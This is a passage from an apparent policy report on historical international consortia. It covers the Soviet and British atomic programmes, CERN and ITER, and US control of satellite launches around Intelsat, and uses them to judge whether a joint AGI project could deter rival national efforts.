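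In the longer run, the Soviet Union could draw on mines in countries it occupied or dominated. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, and an old mine lay across the border in Czechoslovakia. Most of the uranium for the early Soviet programme came from Eastern Europe. Helmreich's *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986) is a history of the Anglo-American attempt to monopolise the "free world's" uranium by buying it. The Trust could not buy ore in Soviet-controlled territory.

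According to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in 1951, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Groves had thought Soviet ore might be usable only if production costs did not matter, and to the Soviet government they did not. Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified the obstacles, including the uranium shortage and ruined industry, but judged them by what an ordinary government could ask of its people. In terms of the earlier model, the Trust raised the cost of the programme (C), but the Soviet state valued the bomb (V) above almost any cost.

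The American bomb had raised that value. The Soviet project was small until August 1945. In May, Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, had asked for only about 400 more people for its main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority.

### What spying added

Secrecy failed earlier than the control of ore. A Soviet agent in London passed on the British physicists' report in October 1941, almost two years before the Quebec Agreement. The most damaging spy inside the project was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov and Khariton, under pressure to work fast, copied its design for the first Soviet test. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, also spied for Moscow, and Stalin knew something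 of the Trust's activities through espionage. Bringing Britain into the project therefore gave Moscow more sources, though Americans such as David Greenglass spied as well.

Secrecy also made uranium harder to control. In early 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent in the United States ordered more than 450 pounds of uranium compounds. Officials at first refused because uranium was on a list of critical materials. Groves intervened to allow the sale because he thought that a refusal would hint at the American project and that the shipment might lead the Americans to the Soviet laboratory.

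Holloway thought that spying had saved the Soviet Union "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), a foundation, which reported his view soon after *Stalin and the Bomb* was published. In the 2018 interview he gave no figure, but said that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, only more slowly. The estimate for the uranium from Germany is somewhat firmer. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought it had saved a year. Holloway takes this to mean a year saved on the first reactor by the uranium found at the tannery, while Oleynikov takes it to mean a year saved on the whole project by all the captured uranium. The CIA judged that the German metallurgists who went to the Soviet Union probably brought forward the production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months.

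These savings overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The metallurgists were processing the captured oxide, and both would have been less useful if spies had not shown that the plutonium route worked.

The delay that the Trust caused is harder to estimate. Gordin believes that its hold on uranium "significantly hampered" the Soviet project. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and it came two years late. But his schedule was too optimistic, and problems with plutonium production shut down the first production reactor for a year. The Soviet Union was also short of ore because it had barely prospected, not because of the Trust. Buying Congolese ore hurt the Soviet project only if Belgium would otherwise have sold that ore to Moscow. The removal of 1,000 tons from Germany by American troops is more likely to have caused a delay, since Soviet search teams were looking for such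 stocks and would soon have controlled the area. Together, these measures could plausibly have delayed the Soviet bomb by about a year, and no one has shown that the delay was longer.

The Soviet crash programme took four years and the American one three and a half. On the outcome scale, the Soviet programme counts as "built and competitive", perhaps after a short delay. The American monopoly lasted four years, longer than Forethought's plan for AGI would require, but most of that time came from the American head start.

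### Britain: from partner to rival

Britain expected the partnership to continue. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records a talk at Roosevelt's home in which the two leaders agreed to collaborate fully for military and commercial purposes after the defeat of Japan, until both decided to stop. "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for atomic work. In November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a further promise of "full and effective cooperation".

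Britain and the United States soon disagreed about what they had promised, in a clear case of hold-up. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for help designing them. American officials were reluctant to help put plutonium plants in a country so exposed in a future war. They also argued that a new agreement would have to go on public record at the United Nations, where talks on international control were under way. By April 1946 the committee was deadlocked. Prime Minister Attlee wrote to Truman that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was now entitled to the information it needed. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science. Arneson also records Attlee's complaint that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where the United States gained, but much less where Britain would benefit.

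Congress turned the refusal into law with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The Act restricted sharing atomic information with any foreign country and made no exception for the wartime partners. Most members of Congress did not know that the Quebec Agreement existed. The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943), lists the agreement's published text as a command paper of 1954.

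In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. The Act does not fully explain their choice, because the deadlock over information and the decision to build the reactors that any plutonium bomb would need both came before it. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, found no immediate military threat behind the decision to build the bomb and traced it to a broad feeling that a great power had to have such a weapon. The ministers also feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe as it had after the First World War. In the model's terms, A (the extra value of ownership) was already high, and the Act then lowered r (the reliability of supply).

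The United States could not cut off the British programme's uranium, because Britain jointly owned the Trust, the agency that bought it. During the war all of the Trust's ore had gone to the American plants. A draft in State Department files shows that Britain then proposed an equal split, which it got in July 1946. Britain soon had far more ore than it could use while the American programme ran short, and this gave Britain bargaining power. In January 1948 the two governments and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser arrangement, which they called a modus vivendi. The United States would get most of the new ore and Britain would run down its stocks, in exchange for information in nine fields. Britain also lost its say over the use of the American bomb. The United States shared less than the British wanted, and Arneson names the 1946 Act as the obstacle.

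In 1949 the Americans proposed to supply Britain with bombs made in the United States if it cut back its own programme. This would have given Britain usable weapons sooner. The British chiefs of staff objected that a first-class power could not depend on others for such an important weapon, and proposed to limit the programme, but not give it up, in exchange for American bombs. Opposition in Washington and the arrest of Fuchs in February 1950 ended the talks. The offer might have been more attractive in 1945, before Britain had spent heavily on its reactors and seen one set of American promises lapse.

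Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union's first test. Britain had taken part in the Manhattan Project, sent scientists to Los Alamos and had plenty of ore, while the Soviet Union had never been a partner in the project. The refusal to share plant designs probably delayed Britain, but so did the modest scale of its effort. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen device with a yield of about ten megatons, roughly 400 times that of the British bomb.

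Britain responded by building a hydrogen bomb too, and a test in November 1957 showed that its design worked. Congress then amended the law so that the United States could share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain qualified, and on 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan called "the Great Prize". The agreement let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, and gave Britain access to American weapon designs.

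Britain therefore appears at several points on the outcome scale. Its first programme was absorbed in 1943. The second was built and competitive by the mid-1950s, in that Britain had its own bombs, although its arsenal was tiny compared with the American one. After 1958 much of its design work merged again with that of the United States. The American refusal to share had not stopped the British programme, and the 1958 law made having a national programme a condition of American help with nuclear weapons, which gave any ally that wanted this help a reason to start building without it.

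### Canada and France

Canada was the only member that did not attempt a bomb. Few countries were better placed to build one, since Canada had uranium, a refinery, a seat on the Combined Policy Committee and, from 1945, a working reactor at Chalk River in Ontario. But there is little sign that its government wanted nuclear weapons, and it could count on American protection either way, so the consortium deserves little credit for Canada's restraint.

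France was never a member, though several of its scientists worked in the Montreal laboratory under British sponsorship. The Quebec Agreement forbade the partners to pass information to third countries, but these scientists kept the knowledge they had gained. Bertrand Goldschmidt had studied the chemistry of extracting plutonium, and Lew Kowarski had led the construction of the Chalk River reactor. Both joined the atomic energy commission that France set up in October 1945. Kowarski's team started the first French reactor in 1948, and Goldschmidt's chemists separated the first French plutonium a year later.

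A shortage of uranium did not hold France back for long either. Prospectors found good ore near Limoges in 1948. By 1953 the United States was helping France look for more in Morocco, using a mining company as cover, but the search found almost nothing, according to Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*. France tested a bomb in February 1960, so its programme also ranks as built and competitive. The fifteen-year wait is weak evidence of the Trust's effect, because French governments did not commit to a weapon until the mid-1950s, when they already had both the ore and the plutonium chemistry.

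## Costs too high for one country: CERN and fusion research

The Soviet government was ready to pay almost anything for a bomb, but no government has wanted a particle accelerator that badly. In physics, the price of the machine may therefore be enough to discourage rivals, without anyone hoarding uranium or guarding secrets. CERN is the usual example, and its record explains much of the appeal of a "CERN for AI". Fusion research is a useful comparison because its joint reactor, ITER, costs even more than CERN's colliders, yet ITER's members still run their own programmes.

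### Why a second collider adds little

A collider accelerates particles and smashes them together. Higher energies let physicists make heavier particles. For protons in a ring, the maximum energy is roughly

E ≈ 0.3 × B × R

where E is the energy in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), B is the strength of the bending magnets in tesla and R is the radius of the bend in metres. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has 8.3-tesla magnets and a bending radius of about 2,800 metres, which gives about 7,000 GeV per beam. Stronger magnets take decades to develop, so physicists who want much more energy need a longer tunnel. Electrons need large rings for a different reason: they lose energy as radiation on every turn, and the loss rises with the fourth power of their energy.

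A country cannot enter this field by starting small. The Future Circular Collider (FCC), which CERN hopes to build after the LHC, would need a 91-kilometre tunnel. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the cost of its first stage, an electron collider, at 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion), slightly more than a third of it for digging. Halving the number of collision points and dropping the top-quark programme would save only about 15 per cent. In Maskin's model, an incumbent deters newcomers best when they cannot start small.

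A collider is also easy to share. It can serve thousands of physicists at once, and a second one of the same kind would mostly repeat its measurements. Repeating measurements helps catch errors, but CERN gets much of that benefit by running two independent general-purpose detectors on the same ring. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of CERN's budget. If the members split the cost of the FCC in their usual proportions, Germany would pay about 3 billion francs for full access to a machine that would cost it 15 billion to build alone.

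CERN also publishes its results, so a country that pays nothing can still read them. The earlier model assumed that a country gets nothing if it neither builds its own facility nor joins a shared one. In fundamental physics it still gets the published results, so it has less reason to build, but also less reason to join. High cost can discourage contributors as well as rivals, and CERN has struggled with this since the LHC.

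### What the Convention requires

These consortia do not rely on a legal ban to prevent rival national programmes. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) leaves every member free to build whatever accelerators it likes. Its only rule against duplication applies to CERN's own laboratories, which must try to avoid repeating research under way in the members' institutes.

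The Convention confines CERN to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, excludes military work and requires publication of the results. These limits removed most of the reasons for a government to want a machine under its own control. Members pay in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. They can choose which programmes to join, but must join at least one in the basic programme. A country that joins late must also pay towards capital costs the others have already paid, which slightly reduces the advantage of waiting.

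### National laboratories inside Europe

CERN's first large machine, the Proton Synchrotron, started in 1959 and reached 28 GeV. Several member states kept building their own accelerators. France had a 3 GeV machine at Saclay from 1958, and Britain opened Nimrod, a 7 GeV proton accelerator near Oxford, in 1964 and NINA, an electron accelerator at Daresbury in north-west England, in 1966. These machines were much less powerful than CERN's, but one country could afford them, and physicists who trained on them then used CERN.

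Most members could not afford both CERN's next accelerator and accelerators of their own. The planned 300 GeV machine would cost 1,150 million francs, then about £110 million. Britain declined to take part in 1968 but changed its mind at the end of 1970. It later closed its own particle accelerators, NINA in 1977 and Nimrod in 1978, and kept paying for the joint one. The same research council paid for the CERN subscription and the home laboratories out of one budget, so this is as clear a case of absorption as any in the record.

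CERN was only partly responsible for the closures. Nimrod could not have stayed at the frontier for long, and nothing suggests that Britain would have built a 300 GeV machine by itself. Without CERN, British physicists might have kept the old accelerators for a few more years or bought time on American ones. CERN took over the money and the people, but cost had probably already ruled out a serious British rival.

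West Germany, a richer member of CERN, had a large accelerator laboratory of its own, DESY in Hamburg. For more than forty years, DESY survived by doing different experiments from CERN's. It specialised in electrons while CERN concentrated on protons. From 1992 it ran HERA, a 6.3-kilometre collider that fired electrons at protons, a combination CERN did not offer. DESY shut HERA down in 2007 and turned mainly to X-ray research.

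### The superpowers build their own

Outside Western Europe, CERN discouraged hardly anyone at first. The leading proton machines alternated between CERN, the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Start | Machine | Builder | Energy per beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Synchrophasotron, Dubna | Soviet Union | 10 GeV |
| 1959 | Proton Synchrotron, Geneva | CERN | 28 GeV |
| 1960 | Alternating Gradient Synchrotron, Brookhaven | United States | 33 GeV |
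| 1967 | U-70, Serpukhov | Soviet Union | 70 GeV |
| 1972 | Main Ring, Fermilab | United States | 200 GeV, later 500 |
| 1976 | Super Proton Synchrotron, Geneva | CERN | 400 GeV |
| 1983 | Tevatron, Fermilab | United States | up to 980 GeV |
| 2008 | Large Hadron Collider, Geneva | CERN | about 7,000 GeV |

Dubna itself became a consortium in 1956, when the Soviet Union turned it into a joint institute with its allies. Brookhaven, near New York, and Fermilab, near Chicago, were national laboratories, and both made discoveries that CERN had missed. Congress authorised $250 million for Fermilab, which the United States could easily afford. All these programmes count as built and competitive with CERN.

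In 1983 CERN's success even prompted a rival project. Its physicists had discovered the W and Z particles, which carry the weak nuclear force, and American physicists feared they were losing their lead. A US government advisory panel recommended abandoning a half-built collider at Brookhaven and building a much larger machine instead, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). It would have collided protons at a combined 40,000 GeV, almost three times the LHC's energy, in a tunnel under Texas.

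The estimated cost of the American Superconducting Super Collider rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993. The Energy Department had counted on large contributions from abroad and got almost nothing. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion, at a time when it was trying to cut the deficit and the United States was no longer competing with the Soviet Union. The Soviet counterpart, a 3,000 GeV collider in a 21-kilometre tunnel at Serpukhov, ran out of money in the 1990s.

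CERN had little to do with either failure. Its council approved the LHC 14 months after Congress cancelled the SSC (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*), so Congress was not reacting to a better machine already under construction in Europe. At most, CERN contributed indirectly. European governments that were paying for CERN had little reason to pay for the SSC as well, and members of Congress knew that American physicists would still have somewhere to work.

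CERN had more influence over what the United States did next. In December 1997 the United States agreed to help build the LHC, and Canelli puts its contribution at around half a billion dollars, roughly a twentieth of the last estimates for the SSC. Fermilab ran the Tevatron until 2011 and did not replace it with another collider at the energy frontier. The LHC thus absorbed part of the American programme, after Congress had cancelled the programme's most ambitious project, the SSC, for domestic reasons. Without the LHC, physicists would have had a much stronger case for a new American machine.

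CERN's LHC had also come close to failing. Canelli, a physicist who is Switzerland's scientific delegate to the CERN Council, recalls that some members were reluctant to commit to it and that CERN shed about 800 permanent staff to absorb the cost. She attributes the two colliders' different outcomes to a willingness to see the project through. Funding arrangements probably mattered too, since Congress could vote on the SSC every year, whereas CERN could build the LHC largely out of regular contributions that its members were already paying.

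### Europe's next collider and China's

CERN and China are now in the same contest. Chinese physicists proposed the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC), a 100-kilometre ring, in 2012, soon after the discovery at the LHC of the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other particles mass. Both the CEPC and the first stage of CERN's FCC would produce large numbers of Higgs bosons for precise study. *CEPC规划及与CERN-FCC合作态势* (Lou, 2026), a set of slides by one of the CEPC's leaders, puts the cost of the Chinese machine at 38 billion yuan and that of the European one at 120 billion. It also describes a consensus that only one of the two will go ahead.

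Scientific American once reported that China hoped to build its collider, the CEPC, within three years, ahead of Europe. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences did not propose it for the 2026–2030 national plan. In CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025), project leader Wang Yifang said the team would apply again in 2030 unless the FCC had been approved by then, in which case "we will seek to join FCC, and give up CEPC".

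Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, called the pause an "opportunity" for Europe, according to the Taipei Times (2025). She said the academy had preferred a smaller, lower-energy collider. Local opponents of the FCC argued instead that China would not have dropped a project of real scientific interest.

The European plan probably did not cause the Chinese delay, because the academy made its decision months before the CERN Council endorsed the FCC. China had also left the collider out of an earlier plan, for 2016 to 2020, when the FCC was only a study. Cheng (2016), in *Exclusion of particle collider in Five-Year Plan 'not fatal'*, reported that the team was then seeking up to 800 million yuan for research, a small fraction of the construction cost. Competing demands on the Chinese science budget are enough to explain both refusals, though officials may privately have hoped that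 Europe would pay for the machine.

The FCC is further along but does not yet have approval either. On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council named the FCC's first stage as the preferred next project, with a decision on construction due in 2028 (CERN Courier, *CERN Council updates the European Strategy*, 2026). According to Guimarães da Costa's *Impressions from the FCC Week* (2026), the scientific communities of 24 of the 25 member states are in favour.

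CERN's member governments have yet to find the money for the LHC's successor. In *Regrouping for success*, the CERN Council's president, Fountas (2026), lists €3 billion proposed in a draft EU budget and €860 million in private pledges, which together would cover about a quarter of the cost. Germany has questioned whether the project is affordable, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). Britain's national research funder has withdrawn support from an upgrade to one of the LHC's existing detectors, and Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026) reports protests from Nobel laureates.

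As of late 2026, neither collider has displaced the other, because China's CEPC is delayed and Europe's FCC lacks funds. If the FCC wins approval in 2028, the Chinese team intends to bring its detector design and expertise to Geneva, and the CEPC would count as absorbed. The team would need the Chinese government's consent, which it is still trying to obtain. If the FCC fails, the Chinese team will probably apply again to build the CEPC, with a strong argument for approval. The high cost that deters rivals now also threatens CERN's own collider, so CERN needs outside help more than it used to. Physics Today quotes the Oxford physicist Daniela Bortoletto as saying that money from countries such as China, Japan and the United States could be crucial.

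### ITER and the national fusion programmes

The Chinese plan that omitted the collider included fusion, as *China 5-Year Plan Prioritizes Quantum Computing, Nuclear Fusion* reports. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the sun. ITER, under construction in southern France, is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine the hot fuel. The EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in November 2006. The EU took on about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each, mostly as components.

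The project overran its budget and schedule. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, gives an original price of €5.9 billion and a planned start in 2016. By that year the estimated construction cost was about €20 billion, and in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. Under a schedule ITER's management proposed in 2024, research would begin in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039. Assembly has recently gone better. The builders installed the sixth of the chamber's nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) dates the installation of the seventh to late November.

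Meanwhile, ITER's members kept their own programmes and started new ones. China has run a tokamak called EAST in Hefei since 2006. In 2025 it began assembling a successor there, BEST, which is smaller than ITER and was due to be finished in 2027. BEST is meant to burn real fusion fuel and release more energy than goes into heating it, years before ITER attempts the same. Jean Paul Allain, head of the US Energy Department's fusion office, estimated in 2024 that China was spending about $1.5 billion a year on fusion, nearly twice the US federal fusion budget.

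Britain had belonged to ITER through the EU, but decided in 2023 not to rejoin after Brexit. In 2025 it promised £2.5 billion over five years for fusion, including a prototype power plant of its own.

Private companies have become rivals too. nuclear-news' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (2026) reproduces a Financial Times count of more than 50, which raised $4.5 billion in a year. The EU, ITER's host and largest funder, is also hedging. Its first fusion strategy, of 2 December 2026, includes two European test facilities for the early 2030s, though the EU also proposes to keep funding ITER, according to 张 and 朱's Xinhua news agency report, *欧盟发布首份核聚变能源战略* (2026).

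The evidence that ITER's delays led to these national and private fusion projects is mostly coincidence in time. EAST was running before ITER had broken ground, and investors had other reasons to back fusion, such as energy shocks, climate change and the electricity demand of AI. But the delays did remove one reason to hold back, since nobody could expect ITER to settle the main technical questions soon.

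### Why fusion attracted more rivals

A CERN member that wants to study the Higgs boson needs nothing beyond CERN. ITER, however, will generate no electricity, so members that ultimately want fusion power stations will have to design them afterwards, using what they have learned. The members share ITER's technical results so that they can do this, and their engineers gain practice by making components. In the earlier model, membership raises p, the chance that a national programme succeeds.

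Owning the result is also worth far more in fusion than in particle physics. The CERN Convention left little to own, but a working reactor design could bring patents, exports and a secure supply of energy. Feore reports that the EU's research commissioner cited projections of a €2 trillion market by 2080 and spoke of winning "a global technology race". Both fields now attract private money. The pledges to the FCC are gifts, whereas investors in fusion companies expect a return.

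The minimum size of a useful machine has fallen too. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. ITER's designers chose a field of 5.3 tesla at the centre of the plasma. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company founded in 2018, used newer superconductors to design its SPARC tokamak for 12.2 tesla, which allowed it to be a small fraction of ITER's size. In a collider, doubling the field only doubles the energy. High costs deter national programmes only while the technology stays expensive. Judging by the models of research races, a lead is also a weak deterrent if a new method can overtake it. SPARC is still unproven, and nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026) notes that no fusion experiment has yet produced more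 electricity than its facility consumes.

Finally, delay matters much less to a physicist than to an energy company. Measurements of the Higgs boson will be about as valuable in 2045, when the FCC might start, as they would be in 2035. But if a company waited for ITER's full results in 2039, a competitor could already have signed up the customers. A government that wants exports would face the same problem.

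## Control of launches and components: Intelsat and Ariane

Communications satellites were expected to be profitable from the start, and a rich country could afford one. In 1967 France and West Germany budgeted $40 million for a pair. Getting them into orbit was harder. The most useful orbit is about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. Throughout the 1960s only American rockets put satellites there, and the United States used this control to protect Intelsat. This policy kept at least one European system out of the market, but it also helped persuade Europe to build the Ariane rocket, which had about half of the world's commercial launch business by the 1990s.

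### How the United States set up Intelsat

AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators in the summer of 1960 that it planned its own satellite network. The satellites would have flown at medium altitude, so the network would have needed many of them, along with expensive ground stations. Most of the traffic, and so most of the profit, was between the United States and Europe. The government wanted a system that also reached poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. President Kennedy promised one in May 1961, in the same speech in which he proposed landing a man on the moon.

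Congress created COMSAT for this purpose in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which Kennedy signed on 31 August. COMSAT's history describes its role as representing the United States in the system. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half the shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. AT&T could therefore invest in the joint system but could no longer have its own, which made it the first rival to be removed, two years before Intelsat existed.

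European governments then negotiated with Washington as a bloc. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. In August 1964 they all signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. The United States got the most control in the early years, when its lead was greatest, and in return it promised to renegotiate at the end of the decade.

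### Counting the votes

Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1 per cent, while other accounts give 61. The higher figure fits the rules better. Later members could hold at most 17 per cent of the votes between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion as they joined. An opening share of 61 per cent could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent, close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 that Forethought reports, but a share of 60.1 could have fallen to 49.9, below that minimum.

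| Votes (per cent) | At the start | With later members at their limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 50.6 |
| Western Europe | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Later members | 0 | 17 |

Nobody could assemble a majority without the United States. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, the Americans also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. At the start, Canada, Japan and Australia could supply only 8.5 of these, so at least 4 had to come from Europe, and a united Europe could block the decision. If the deadlock lasted 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5 points, which the three non-European allies could supply on their own. Once enough new members had joined, the Americans could reach 12.5 without any European votes. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

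These votes gave the United States a veto over what Intelsat did. The interim agreements committed every member to a single global system, but the votes could not physically stop a member from building a satellite outside Intelsat. American control over rockets and export licences was a much better means of doing so.

### What Washington could refuse

In September 1965, five months after Intelsat's first satellite went up, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (NSAM 338; Bundy, 1965) informed the agencies concerned that President Johnson had approved a policy on helping other countries with communications satellites. The policy barred American agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage a separate foreign system. Governments that wanted satellite or rocket technology had to promise in writing to use it within Intelsat's rules.

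In July 1967, Rostow (1967) set out the revised policy for the same agencies in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*. It covered complete satellites and rockets, their components, detailed engineering drawings, production equipment and methods, and launches. It did not cover ground stations, general descriptions of spacecraft or ordinary scientific publications.

Suppose a French company wanted to buy the small thrusters that hold a satellite in position. American officials would first ask whether the thrusters were critical, meaning that without them France would need much more time or money, or end up with a worse satellite. If so, they would ask how France would use the satellite. They would have grounds to refuse if that use conflicted with Intelsat's single global system or, for a military satellite, with the American defence network. They would not have to accept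 the company's account of its plans, because the directive allowed agencies to find out for themselves.

The government refused requests by denying an export licence. The State Department's munitions control system handled goods on the list of military items, and the Commerce Department handled the rest. The same two tests applied to launches, even those of experimental satellites.

By 1967, the wording of NSAM 338 was that the United States "may decline" to help with satellites outside Intelsat. Forethought's timeline describes the policy as prohibiting such launches, which was too strong at least by that date. This discretion was useful to the United States in bargaining, but it also meant that no foreign government could be sure of a launch until it had asked for one. A directive of April 1964 also restricted American help with France's nuclear missiles, which made it harder for France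 to get help with a satellite launcher because the two use much of the same technology.

Some American officials thought the policy might backfire. In April 1966 a NASA paper argued that if the controls were too strict, Intelsat's major partners might conclude that the United States did not mean to let them compete, and build a rival system together. A month later Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, warned that Europe might redirect its whole space effort into competition with the United States. Both warnings came seven years before the decision to build Ariane, so they are better evidence than anything said about American policy after Ariane had succeeded.

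### Canada and Symphonie

Canada tested the policy first. It wanted American rockets to launch its domestic communications satellites, which posed little threat to Intelsat's international traffic. In *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, O'Malley (1968) still advised J. D. O'Connell, the head of the White House telecommunications office, to reject the draft Canadian terms. If the United States launched a Canadian system wholly independent of Intelsat, it would have no good reason to refuse to launch a European one.

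O'Connell made the same case the next day, describing launches as "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments to INTELSAT". Canada still got its launch in November 1972, after an exchange of letters clarified the terms.

Symphonie was the European satellite that worried O'Connell. France and West Germany had created it in June 1967 by merging two national projects, although both countries belonged to Intelsat. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), they wanted to catch up with American industry, win more of Intelsat's contracts and gain influence over how Intelsat developed. They called Symphonie an experiment, but American officials had reason to doubt that this was its only purpose. Within months, people in the project were saying privately that it was the first stage of a working system. A French official confirmed this early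 in 1968, then said later that year that France had dropped the idea.

In October 1968, NASA answered a request to launch Symphonie. It offered to launch the satellite for a fee if both sides could agree on what made it experimental, and said that any later operational system would have to comply with Intelsat's rules. The project's directors recalled taking this as a refusal to launch an operational European system. A telegram from the US embassy in Paris, filed with O'Connell's memorandum, records a milder response at the time. Robert Aubinière, the head of the French space agency, told NASA's representative that he personally thought the reply was good. A French foreign ministry official also called it favourable, but regretted that the American definition of an experiment was so narrow that it seemed to rule out regular government traffic.

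Symphonie's sponsors planned to use Europa II, a rocket that the European consortium ELDO was developing. It could lift only about 400 pounds (180 kilograms) to the required orbit, so the designers cut the satellite's transmitting antennas from three to two. In the spring of 1970 they failed to buy several important subsystems from American manufacturers. The CIA does not explain why, but it had little doubt that the French and Germans could develop the parts themselves, though with more delay. By then the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, partly because the two countries had to keep dividing the work equally. The lack of American parts delayed Symphonie but did not stop it.

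The lack of a rocket was more serious. Europa II failed on its first flight in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. France and West Germany approached both superpowers. The Soviet Union had no objection to launching Symphonie but could not do so before 1976, so only the United States could launch it on an acceptable schedule. The three governments settled the terms in notes of 21 and 24 June 1974, *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974). France and West Germany confirmed that the satellites were experimental and agreed to follow Intelsat's decisions if Symphonie ever became operational.

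American rockets launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes the contract as allowing only experimental and humanitarian use, which ended the hope of a commercial competitor to Intelsat. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, a history by the successor of the companies that built the satellites, says they worked for about ten years and some 40 countries took part in the experiments. Symphonie therefore counts as built but marginal. Because the technology worked, the restriction on its use is the clearest success of the American policy.

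### The argument over launch guarantees

Meanwhile, Europe had come close to giving up its own rocket. In 1969 NASA invited European governments to help build the Space Shuttle and other projects that would follow the Apollo moon landings. The Americans wanted Europe to pay at least 10 per cent of the Shuttle's development, then about $1 billion. The chief European negotiator, the Belgian minister Théo Lefèvre, said this was roughly what a European launcher would cost. Europe could not afford both, so if it chose the Shuttle, it would need a guarantee that the United States would sell it launches without political conditions.

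In October 1970 the State Department offered a US launch for a European regional satellite unless Intelsat made a finding against the satellite. The Europeans understood that such a finding would require a two-thirds vote of the members. COMSAT objected to the offer in December.

The American negotiator, Alexis Johnson, had hoped that Europe would abandon its launcher, and thought this would suit COMSAT too. But his January 1971 letter to COMSAT's president, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, reversed the burden of proof, so that the United States would promise a launch only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members voted in favour. According to the covering memorandum, the letter used, with slight changes, wording that Johnson's office had received the day before.

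Intelsat had 77 members at the time, and each would have one vote on such questions. If all of them voted, the first version would have required 52 votes to stop a European satellite, so Europe would have needed only 26 supporters. Under the second version, Europe needed 52 supporters, so 26 opponents could stop the satellite. Johnson told COMSAT that there was "only the remotest possibility" of winning two-thirds against American opposition.

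U.S. officials were still divided that August. *Items of Interest* (1971), a memorandum by NASA's deputy administrator, describes a meeting with Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser. Johnson proposed to guarantee a launch if Intelsat approved it or the United States did not object. The president's science adviser and the head of the new White House telecommunications office called this a "blatant U.S. veto" and wanted to sell Europe rockets that it could launch from its own territory for any peaceful purpose. Johnson replied that COMSAT and an influential senator would not accept that.

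Johnson's letter to Lefèvre of 1 September 1971 made some concessions to the critics. The United States would launch any system that Intelsat had approved, and expected to launch any that the United States had supported, even without Intelsat's approval. In other cases it would decide based on how far the Europeans had changed their plans. It would also sell rockets for launch from foreign soil. None of this required Europe to help pay for the Shuttle. Johnson expected to support one sample European system, which American officials thought would do "measurable, but not significant, economic harm" to Intelsat. But the United States opposed offering services beyond television across the wider region Europe wanted to cover, which included North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

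President Nixon announced the White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* on 9 October 1972, extending these assurances to every country. The United States would launch satellites for payment and without discrimination, if they were for peaceful purposes and consistent with international agreements. The policy's wording was more generous than that of NSAM 338, but European officials concentrated on the condition about agreements, which they took to mean that an unfavourable vote in Intelsat would in practice be binding.

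### Why Europe built Ariane

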